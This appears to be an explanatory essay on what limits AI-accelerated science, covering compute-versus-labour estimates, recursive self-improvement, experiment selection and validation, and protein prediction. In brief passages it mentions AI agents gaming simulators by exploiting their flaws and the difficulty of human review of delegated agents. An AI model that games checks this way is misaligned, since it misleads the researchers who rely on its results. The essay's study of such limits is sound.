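OpenAI's later results show that people can also cause delays before a proof is public. On 26 October, the company claimed that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof and left five physicists to decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. At the same time, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations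 must be. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are helping to examine the disproof, but their group stressed that taking part doesn't certify it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The day before the announcements, an independent panel of mathematicians advised companies not to choose in advance who receives results first.

Computing power can be scarce in mathematics too. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power for a solution. OpenAI denied the allegations. At that price, attempting all 4,000 problems would cost $60 billion. The October results needed far less computing on average, but the hardest problems may remain expensive even when ordinary ones cost little to solve.

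### Can thinking replace computing power in AI research?

AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. More researchers can propose more methods, but they can't test them all without more chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far better planning and analysis can make up for the experiments they can't run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the rate at which AI algorithms improve:

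rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is research effort, a CES function of labour and computing power. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's work.

Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power for experiments caps F, so progress can explode only if φ is above 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers would also have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ is above 1, which they consider possible.

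To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each firm chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for its research, which gives:

ln(computing power per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing power)

They found σ = 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. At this value, when the price of computing power halves, a firm uses six times as much of it per employee.

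Their second version counts experiments instead of computing power. As AI firms build larger models, they may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research computing by the amount used to train the firm's models, which gives the number of full-size experiments the firm could run. They found σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

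The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves, wages stay the same, and a firm buys six times as much computing power per employee. Measured in computing power, the firm appears to have switched readily to the cheaper input, and σ is ln 6 / ln 2 = 2.58. But if a full-size experiment now also needs six times as much computing power, the firm can run only as many experiments per employee as before, and each costs three times as much. Measured in experiments, σ is zero, because the firm hasn't replaced any experiments with labour even though their price has risen.

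Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the firm's models shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The data are too poor to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much for research as for training in every year. The number of full-size experiments, on which the second version depends, therefore never changes in their data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ wouldn't be affected, but if the true ratio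 changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, their first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1, the dividing line in their theory. If labour and computing power have equal weight and start at equal levels, extra labour can still raise research effort up to about 300-fold when σ is 0.89, but cannot raise it at all when σ is 0.

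### When AI speeds up its own improvement

Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier estimates inconclusive. The new paper asks whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers improve the algorithms again. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

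e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

All three terms are elasticities, so each gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- e₁ is the effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, apart from any help from AI.
- e₂ is the effect of more capable AI on that rate.
- e₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability.

If the sum is above 1, making the algorithms 1% better raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, AI still helps, but percentage growth slows unless firms add people or chips.

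To estimate whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The first factor, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are each estimated to have roughly tripled every year, which makes the return ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests. The last factor is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven points, to the index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

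Research effort had to triple to make algorithms three times as efficient. The loop can sustain itself only if the seven points gained are enough to triple research effort again.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by only about 9%. Their estimate uses a survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the gain was close to zero in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and spreading the fourfold gain over those points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point. At this rate, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of the required three.

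The true figure could be much lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and the survey was about a different model from the one used to count the points. The engineers were also estimating the gain in their own work, but research depends on computing power as well. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, making labour four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and each point is then worth about 3%.

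But 9% is an average, and recent improvements may have helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below even the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15%.

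Their calculation also assumes that better algorithms help small and large models equally. Evidence they cite suggests that larger models benefit more, so a firm that stopped adding chips might gain less from new algorithms than the calculation implies.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger. The first conclusion is a reasonable best guess, though plausible changes to the inputs can reverse it. They also warn that an acceleration might be confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising software and proving theorems, with much slower progress elsewhere.

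### The firms' own figures

AI firms have published measurements of how much AI speeds up their research, but outsiders can't easily check them. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. It also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. DeBardeleben notes that these figures are preliminary, that extra computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments, and that more activity doesn't necessarily mean more scientific progress.

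OpenAI's figure doesn't show that an agent's workday is as useful as a person's. If it were, the research organisation would have 4.1 times as much labour as its human staff alone. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weights in producing research, and computing power stays fixed. The extra labour would then raise research effort about 2.3-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, and not at all if σ is zero.

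Anthropic's self-reported figures get smaller as they get closer to measuring progress. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the engineers in its survey estimated that their own productivity had risen about fourfold. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. A bottleneck would produce this pattern, since extra code helps little if experiments have to wait for chips. But the engineers may also have overestimated their gain, and a line of AI-written code may be worth less than a human-written one.

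OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns. This limit came from human decisions rather than a shortage of chips or ideas.

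## Choosing what to test and checking what is found

A computer can check much of a mathematical proof, but nobody can confirm a claim about a new alloy without making the alloy and measuring it. If AI produces hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them, research has to wait for instruments, and for people to decide what to test and what the results mean. DeBardeleben calls this the scarcity inversion.

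He imagines a future in which AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Four things then become scarce:

- Selection: deciding which questions and proposals deserve more work.
- Physical access: getting the experiment, measurement or observation that a proposal needs.
- Validation: working out which claims the results support, and how firmly.
- Institutional choice: deciding whether those claims justify action, more money or an accepted risk, and who answers for the decision.

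His example is an invented search for a material that survives an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has time to measure only two, and that would be true even if the agents had proposed a million. Researchers must then check the measurements against calibration records and each sample's history before declaring success.

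A longer list might make those two slightly better. Suppose the materials' true quality and the simulation's errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top candidate's apparent lead over an ordinary material is simulation error. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the top candidate's expected true lead by only about a quarter. A perfect simulation of the original 10,000 would raise it by about 40%, but improving a simulation usually requires new measurements.

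Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, also expect that as ideas become easier to generate, the backlog will move to laboratory testing unless somebody invests heavily in it. They note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational design and faster screening. They add that AI could make patients scarcer by proposing treatments for ever smaller groups. That may happen, but cancer drugs aimed at a biological marker have so far spent less time in trials than other cancer drugs.

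### Ranking candidates before testing them

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model research as a search through a ranked list. A prediction, from a person or an AI, gives each candidate a probability of success, q. Each test costs c, and the first success is worth V. The laboratory starts with the most promising candidate and works down the list. It stops when it finds a success or reaches a candidate for which:

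q × V < c

Suppose a laboratory has 20 compounds, a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $50,000. A compound is then worth testing if its chance of success is at least 5%. At first the laboratory can't tell the compounds apart, and each has a 10% chance. It is willing to test all 20, but it will probably find a success before the end. The expected number of tests is the sum of the chances that each test takes place:

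1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 8.8

A better prediction then shows that four of the compounds have a 40% chance each and the other sixteen only 2.5%. The expected number of working compounds is still two, but only four are now worth testing:

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ ≈ 2.2

| | Weak ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **One test at a time** | | |
| Most tests worth running | 20 | 4 |
| Average number of tests | 8.8 | 2.2 |
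| Chance of success | 88% | 87% |
| Expected profit | $439,000 | $762,000 |
| **All tests at once** | | |
| Tests worth running | 7 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 52% | 87% |
| Expected profit | $172,000 | $670,000 |

The better ranking cuts the average number of tests by three-quarters. The chance of success falls slightly because the laboratory does not test sixteen compounds that had a one-in-three chance of including a success. If a test cost $20,000, those compounds would be worth testing too, and the chance of success would rise to 91%. Better prediction can therefore shorten or lengthen the list of candidates worth testing, as Agrawal and colleagues show.

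When tests are slow, the laboratory may prefer to run them all at once. It then can't save money by stopping after a success, so fewer tests are worth running. It runs seven tests with the weak ranking and succeeds about half the time, whereas with the better ranking it runs four and succeeds 87% of the time.

In the model, a laboratory can buy any number of tests at the same price, which isn't true of telescope time. Suppose instead that it can run only 100 tests a year and has plenty of projects like this one. It would find about 10 successes a year with the weak ranking and 40 with the better one. With perfect predictions it would find 100, which is the maximum because every success needs at least one test. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

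Many fields are still far from that ceiling. Only about 7% of drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases, so choosing perfectly which drugs to test could yield about 14 times as many successful drugs from the same number of candidates.

### How well AI chooses hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents based on the company's Gemini model. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe how some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise or revise them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament of simulated debates. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, that rises when it wins. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in the process had higher ratings than earlier ones.

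But an AI decides which hypotheses win, so a higher rating doesn't show that a hypothesis is more likely to be true. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that Co-Scientist never calculates how probable each proposed mechanism is given the data. DeBardeleben cites a separate test in which AI systems ranked hypotheses from published research. A method based on the model's confidence did better than asking an AI to judge, but was still far from reliable.

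Biomedical experts also ranked Co-Scientist's answers to 11 problems against those of three other AI models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). They preferred Co-Scientist overall, but its average rank was 2.36, and four equally good systems would each average 2.5. Over 11 problems, a difference that small could easily be chance. The other models were also much weaker than today's.

The laboratory results are more impressive. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that killed leukaemia cells in a dish, and new targets for treating liver scarring. In a third case, researchers asked it how certain pieces of DNA end up in many species of bacteria, and it proposed the explanation they had already found in unpublished experiments.

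These successes show that Co-Scientist can produce good hypotheses, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose among them without help. Expert scientists guided the system and decided which experiments to prioritise. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes large-scale experimental validation as infeasible, and nobody knows how the hypotheses the experts passed over would have performed. According to Nature Asia (2026), the developers intend a scientist to remain involved at all times.

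Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the system by saying that the search for the right idea has become a significant bottleneck. This claim and the scarcity inversion can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because a field can have too many hypotheses but too few good ones. The laboratory with 20 compounds had plenty of candidates but didn't know which four were promising.

### A peak that AI scientists missed

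*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, November 2026) tested how well AI agents choose experiments without an expert's help. Each agent had to find an equation linking an output to three inputs. The relationship was mostly smooth, but it had a narrow peak covering 7% of the range of one input. The peak rose above the smooth curve by up to 31 times the typical measurement error, so it would have been hard to miss in a measurement near its centre.

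Cang gave the same 32 problems, each with a peak in a different place, to two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The models began each problem with measurements at four points, all outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, they could propose up to three equations and choose two more points to measure.

| Method | Trials with a measurement in the peak | Trials with the right equation |
|---|---|---|
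| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Random points | 82% expected | – |
| Middle of the widest gap | 32 of 32 | – |

The two simple methods only choose points and don't propose equations. Both agents reached the peak less often than random choice would have.

Cang traces the failure to two sensible habits. Scientists prefer simple theories until the data require complicated ones, and they often run the experiment on which their leading theories disagree most. Here, the scoring rule penalised extra parameters, and without a measurement inside the peak, nothing justified the parameters needed to describe it. The leading equations were therefore all smooth curves, which gave the same predictions in the region of the peak and slightly different ones near one end of the range.

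GPT-6.1-Sol followed these disagreements closely and took 70% of its measurements at just two values of the input. In a typical round, its three leading equations differed by less than the error of a single measurement, so its experiments were testing differences too small to matter. Sonnet spread its measurements more widely, but took most of them at whole numbers. It reached 19 of the 23 peaks that included a whole number and none of the nine that fell between whole numbers.

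Sonnet usually succeeded if it found the peak early enough to follow up. In a larger set of 64 trials, it reached the peak in 32 and found the right equation in 11 of those. It succeeded in all ten trials where it measured at least three different positions inside the peak. It never succeeded when the first strong signal came in the last three rounds.

Cang recommends spreading early measurements across the widest gaps and then concentrating on anything unexpected. This is plausible, but Cang didn't test agents told to do this. The rule of measuring the middle of the widest gap also had an advantage over the agents, because it searched along the input that contained the peak, while the agents didn't know which input mattered. The study used a single artificial system, and the agents couldn't run code or use a calculator, as a real AI scientist could.

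Testing such choices on real science is harder, because the test must supply data for any experiment an agent designs. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) offers 52 tasks based on the records of real laboratories. Each task includes a "twin" of the laboratory that returns readings for new experiments.

A research programme can make the same mistake as GPT-6.1-Sol on a larger scale. DeBardeleben warns that every project may look sensible on its own while all of them rest on the same false assumption. He wants facilities to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work. Many of these experiments would not be worth running under the stopping rule, which counts only the chance of immediate success and leaves out what a laboratory might learn from a failure. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest an extension in which a laboratory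 also runs tests to improve its predictions.

### What a positive result shows

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that a positive test is always right. Suppose instead that a test detects 80% of true hypotheses but gives a positive result for 5% of false ones. If a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses and only 10 are true, it gets 8 correct positives and about 50 false ones, so roughly six in seven of its apparent discoveries are wrong. If better selection raises the number of true hypotheses among the 1,000 to 400, the laboratory gets 320 correct positives and 30 false ones, and fewer than one in eleven is wrong. Making hypotheses easier to generate therefore makes checking harder if most of them are poor, while good selection makes it easier.

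Repeating an experiment catches some false positives, but it doesn't catch a mistaken interpretation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that an AI system can follow the right procedure, measure correctly and draw a consistent conclusion while asking the wrong question or overlooking another explanation. It cites A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making new materials. Its scientists published their results in 2023, but had to revise their claims in January 2026 about which materials were new and how well the syntheses had worked.

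### Could AI make choosing and checking cheap too?

DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument. Choosing experiments and checking results both involve reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. In the example with 20 compounds, better ranking has already quadrupled the number of successes per test. The agents in Cang's study failed because they chose poorly, and better instructions or models might correct this. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect some stages of research to keep needing human judgement, but they assume this for roughly the next ten years rather than demonstrate it.

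DeBardeleben replies that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. Tomašev and colleagues consider two ways around this and find both incomplete. One is to test hypotheses on old records, but these usually show only that two things occurred together, not that one caused the other. For example, patients who took a drug may have recovered more often because doctors gave it to healthier patients. The other is simulation, but simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding designs that score well by exploiting a simulator's flaws. Both methods can save tests by ruling out weak candidates, but somebody still has to test the rest.

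DeBardeleben's other reply is that an AI can estimate the risk of an experiment, but an institution has to decide whether to accept that risk and answer for the outcome. A laboratory director who misuses her authority may lose her job. He argues that today's AI agents don't face such consequences, so giving them control of an experiment doesn't make them responsible for it. Some choices also depend on the institution's purpose. In the materials example, an agent could calculate which of the two candidates would teach researchers more, but the project leader might prefer the one that meets an urgent need.

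Accountability is a less rigid limit than measurement, because institutions can choose how much authority to delegate. DeBardeleben accepts that agents could run low-risk experiments on their own, provided a named person or body remains responsible. A safety committee could approve a thousand routine experiments at once by setting limits on temperature, materials and cost. The need for individual approval would then cause delays mainly for experiments that put people at risk or use something scarce, such as weeks on a unique instrument. DeBardeleben doesn't estimate how long these delays would last. He works for a national laboratory, and he argues that such laboratories will matter more because they combine rare facilities with public authority.

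Delegation is hard to supervise, however. A team of agents can make thousands of decisions between human checks. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each decision can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing everything would lose most of the speed gained by delegating. If she hurries, her approval may become a formality. DeBardeleben wants the agents to identify the few decisions that need a person and explain why, but this works only if they recognise their own mistakes. In Cang's study, GPT-6.1-Sol would have had little reason to flag a problem, because its leading equations agreed with one another and fitted the data it had chosen to collect.

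## How intelligence gets round a bottleneck, and how long it takes

A 101st pilot adds nothing to an air force with 100 planes until somebody builds another plane. In economics, the short run is a period in which some inputs are fixed, and the long run is a period long enough to change all of them. A ceiling calculated for a laboratory with fixed equipment and methods is a short-run ceiling.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 days of instrument time a month. Its current method takes 10 hours of thinking and 10 days of instrument time per project. Other methods require more careful planning but fewer measurements.

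| Method | Thinking per project | Instrument days per project | Projects a month | Total thinking a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 hours | 10 | 10 | 100 hours |
| Careful | 20 hours | 5 | 20 | 400 hours |
| Very careful | 40 hours | 2.5 | 40 | 1,600 hours |

With any one method, extra thinking can't replace instrument time, so σ is 0. But each method in the table needs half the instrument time per project and twice the thinking of the one above it, so σ is 1 for a laboratory that has time to change methods. Sixteen times as much thinking quadruples that laboratory's output with the same instruments. Changing methods is slow because the staff have to learn the new method, and somebody may have to invent it first.

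Most estimates of σ describe methods people already use. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that implies a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. (Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is not the Charles Jones of the weak-link model.) The study examined how research results depended on the researchers, so it gives little evidence of how far σ would rise after ten years of searching for better methods.

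### Why the long-run response is larger

In 1947, the economist Paul Samuelson named this pattern the Le Chatelier principle, after a French chemist who had studied how a chemical equilibrium shifts when disturbed. The principle is that, starting from a long-run equilibrium, demand for an input responds more to a change in its price in the long run than in the short run. Samuelson's version covered small price changes, and Milgrom and Roberts (1996) extended it to large ones in *The LeChatelier Principle*.

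If thinking becomes cheaper, a laboratory first uses more of it with the equipment it has. Later, it can change the equipment. If the extra thinking makes robots more useful, the laboratory buys robots, which in turn make thinking more useful. If the extra thinking makes some equipment unnecessary, the laboratory gives that equipment up and relies on thinking in its place. In both cases, the change in equipment further increases how much thinking the laboratory uses.

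The principle gives the direction of the change, but not its size or how long it takes. It also concerns how much thinking people use, not how fast knowledge grows. Benjamin Jones describes an opposing force. If progress gets harder as a field advances, a jump in AI's abilities has its largest effect at the start. Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year, each improvement of the same absolute size takes the same effort, and AI multiplies the effort tenfold. The technology improves by 20% in the first year, but by the time it is ten times as good, the same absolute yearly improvement is only 2%. Jones cites evidence that growth fades with progress in computer chips and in the economy as a whole, though not necessarily at this rate.

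### Effort flows to the scarce input

John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this directed technical change, and Daron Acemoglu worked out much of the modern theory. The CES formula shows when to expect it. If σ is 0.5 and intelligence has grown a hundredfold while other inputs stayed fixed, making the other inputs 1% more productive raises output by 0.99%, compared with 0.01% for making intelligence 1% more productive. Almost all the reward for invention therefore comes from easing the bottleneck. If σ were 2, the fixed inputs would not put a ceiling on output, and about nine-tenths of the reward would come from improving intelligence further.

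The best-measured case is oil. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) uses American data from 1949 onwards to estimate how easily labour and capital can replace fossil fuel. From one year to the next, they hardly can (σ is close to zero). But energy-saving technology, which had barely improved for decades, began to improve rapidly when oil prices jumped in the 1970s. Models that work in five-year steps use a σ of about 0.5. Hassler and colleagues estimate that fuel's share of the economy's income will settle at around 7%. Without research into saving energy, it would eventually approach 100%.

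Science may not respond to a bottleneck as well as the oil market did. Rising fuel bills in the 1970s gave every business a financial reason to save energy. There is less profit in shortening a four-month ethics review, because the delay doesn't raise anyone's bills. Redirecting research can also slow progress elsewhere. In the same data, other technology improved more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster. But Hassler and colleagues assume that the total amount of research is fixed, and abundant AI would ease this trade-off by adding more research.

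When σ is below 1, a field ends up growing only as fast as its slowest essential input. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, says that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve." Intelligence can raise that limit by expanding the scarce input or by getting more knowledge from each unit of it:

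growth of the field = growth of the scarce input + growth in the knowledge each unit yields

If laboratories grow by 3% a year and nothing else changes, a field limited by laboratory work produces 1.3 times as much after ten years. If AI also raises the knowledge gained from each experiment by 20% a year, the field produces 8.3 times as much. Growth continues at that rate only until something else, such as the number of patients available for trials, becomes the bottleneck.

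### Predicting instead of measuring

The most complete way to get round an experiment is to predict its result. The best example is predicting the shapes of proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions. A protein's shape largely determines what it can bind to. Working out one shape by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). The company's AlphaFold system predicts shapes from the amino acid sequence alone, and a free database holds 200 million of its predictions.

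AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain often change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in only one would spoil the fit between them. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from known structures, then outputs the position of each atom and an estimate of the prediction's accuracy. In a blind test on structures that laboratories had solved but not released, its median error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom.

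DeepMind began its protein-folding project in 2016, so the thinking took about four years. Collecting the data took much longer, because laboratories had been depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. By 2020 it held about 170,000, which at $100,000 each would have cost $17 billion. Without the archive, a superintelligent team in 2016 would have had to work out the physics of folding some other way or first measure a large number of proteins.

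AlphaFold brought a real but partial gain. Experimental structures covered about 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. Much of the rest has no fixed shape. AlphaFold usually gives a single shape even for proteins that work by switching between several, and it doesn't predict what a protein does. Ding adds that when researchers used the later AlphaFold 3 to screen newly designed proteins, a substantial share of those that passed then failed in the laboratory.

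Benjamin Jones cites AlphaFold as an enormous improvement in a narrow task that does little on its own for drug design as a whole. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and finding the target's structure takes one of them, getting the structure instantly makes the project only 9% faster. This calculation leaves out targets that nobody would have attempted without a structure, so the true benefit could be larger.

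Collecting training data needn't take fifty years again. Ding describes one project that produced about 776,000 measurements of protein folding stability, all made with the same method under the same conditions. The method can test up to 900,000 short proteins in a week. Another project collected chemical measurements on about two million RNA sequences. Both were possible because each had a cheap test that worked on a huge number of samples at once. Crystallographers can't do this because each protein needs its own crystal.

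Several groups now want to do for whole cells what AlphaFold did for proteins, by building a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond when, for example, a researcher switches off a gene or adds a drug. Data are arriving quickly. In 2025, the company Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements of gene activity in 100 million cells, covering about 1,100 drugs and 50 types of cancer cell. But there are about 200 million possible pairs of human genes to switch off, and the response can differ by cell type, dose and time. No laboratory can test more than a tiny fraction of these combinations, so a useful model has to make accurate predictions far outside its training data.

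Early results were poor. In a 2025 paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and two colleagues compared seven deep-learning models that predict the effect of switching genes on or off. None beat simple baselines, such as adding together the separate effects of two genes to predict their joint effect. Newer models may do better, but there is still reason not to assume that AlphaFold's success will be repeated, because a protein's structure is a much better defined target than a cell's behaviour.

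Psychologists are trying the same substitution, using simulated participants in place of people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop in which one AI invents experiments, another simulates the participants, a third writes theories to explain the simulated behaviour, and a fourth picks out the interesting results. The simulator would be a model such as Centaur, which learned from more than ten million choices people made in earlier experiments. Researchers would then test the best findings on real people and use the results to correct the simulator.

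The correction is essential because, as Jagadish and colleagues warn, simulated participants may drift towards an average person, reflect mostly Western and educated populations, or behave plausibly for the wrong reasons. A theory that explains the simulator's mistakes would look like a discovery until somebody tested it on people. The loop could therefore spare researchers many experiments on ideas that lead nowhere, but fewer on ideas that turn out to matter.

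### Cheaper instruments and new tools

When prediction fails, better instruments can make measurement cheap. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, $8,000 in late 2011 and $500 in 2022. The cost fell fastest between late 2007 and late 2011, by about 900-fold, compared with about 13-fold over the previous six years.

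The burst came from a new method. Older machines read a limited number of DNA fragments at a time. The new ones fixed millions of fragments to a surface, added one fluorescent letter at a time to all of them, and photographed the result. Two Cambridge chemists, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, conceived one of the main versions in 1997, and their company sold its first machine in 2006. The institute also began funding research in 2004 specifically to bring the cost down to $1,000.

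Better thinking might have shortened those nine years, but the inventors had to get the chemistry, enzymes and optics to work together, which took many rounds of testing. They also improved throughput far more than latency. A large run still takes a day or two because the machine has to add the letters one after another.

Cheap sequencing then revealed more genetic changes than laboratories could readily test. The average person has more than 9,000 single-letter changes in their DNA that alter a protein, according to Griffin and colleagues, and a laboratory test of what such changes do often covers just one protein. DeepMind's AlphaMissense model sorts 89% of the 71 million possible changes into likely harmful and likely harmless. Researchers can use it to choose which to test, though about eight million remain unclassified and the other labels are predictions. Cheap sequencing had also supplied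 many of the related sequences that AlphaFold depends on, so it helped ease a bottleneck in a neighbouring field years later.

Amodei cites the 25 years between knowing of CRISPR and editing genes with it. Its history shows which delays thinking could have removed:

- **1987 to 2003.** Japanese biologists noticed strange repeats in bacterial DNA, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2003, the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared about 4,500 of the sequences between such repeats with public databases. Only 88 resembled anything known, and about two-thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. He concluded that CRISPR was an immune system.
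- **2003 to 2005.** Several journals rejected his paper before one published it.
- **2005 to 2012.** In 2007, scientists at a food company confirmed the idea by exposing yogurt bacteria to viruses. Others worked out the parts of the system. In 2012, a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that one of its enzymes could cut DNA at a place of their choosing.
- **2012 to 2023.** Researchers edited human cells within about six months, but regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR treatment until late 2023.

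An AI could have done Mojica's search in hours, and a better journal would have saved more than a year. A cleverer biologist might also have thought of using the immune system for editing as soon as it was known. But even in 2003, 98% of the sequences matched nothing, because so few viruses had been sequenced, and the first complete genome of a bacterium was not finished until 1995. Researchers therefore spent much of the first sixteen years waiting for data, and most of the last eleven making the technique safe and testing it in patients. Some of Amodei's 25 years could have been avoided, but a tenfold speed-up would have required faster sequencing and experiments as well as faster thinking.

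### More laboratories, run by robots

The remaining option is to run more experiments. In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software uses each result to choose the next one. The speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected vary widely. One robotic system made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, which is only 1.7 times as fast. Another platform heated a material in ten minutes instead of two to six hours. This reduced latency, but it depended on a different heating method as well as on robots.

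A protein engineering project shows how much time is lost between experiments. The work would have taken six to twelve months by hand, and took six with an automated laboratory, including shipping delays. The team thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If so, most of the six months was spent waiting for deliveries and machine time, and the proteins themselves require much less time.

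In a more recent test, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making protein outside living cells, and robots at a large facility run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them over six rounds. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported in February 2026 that the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40%. The problem suited automation unusually well because the reactions take hours and thousands fit on a few hundred plates. The companies assessed their own work, used one standard protein, and still needed people to handle the chemicals.

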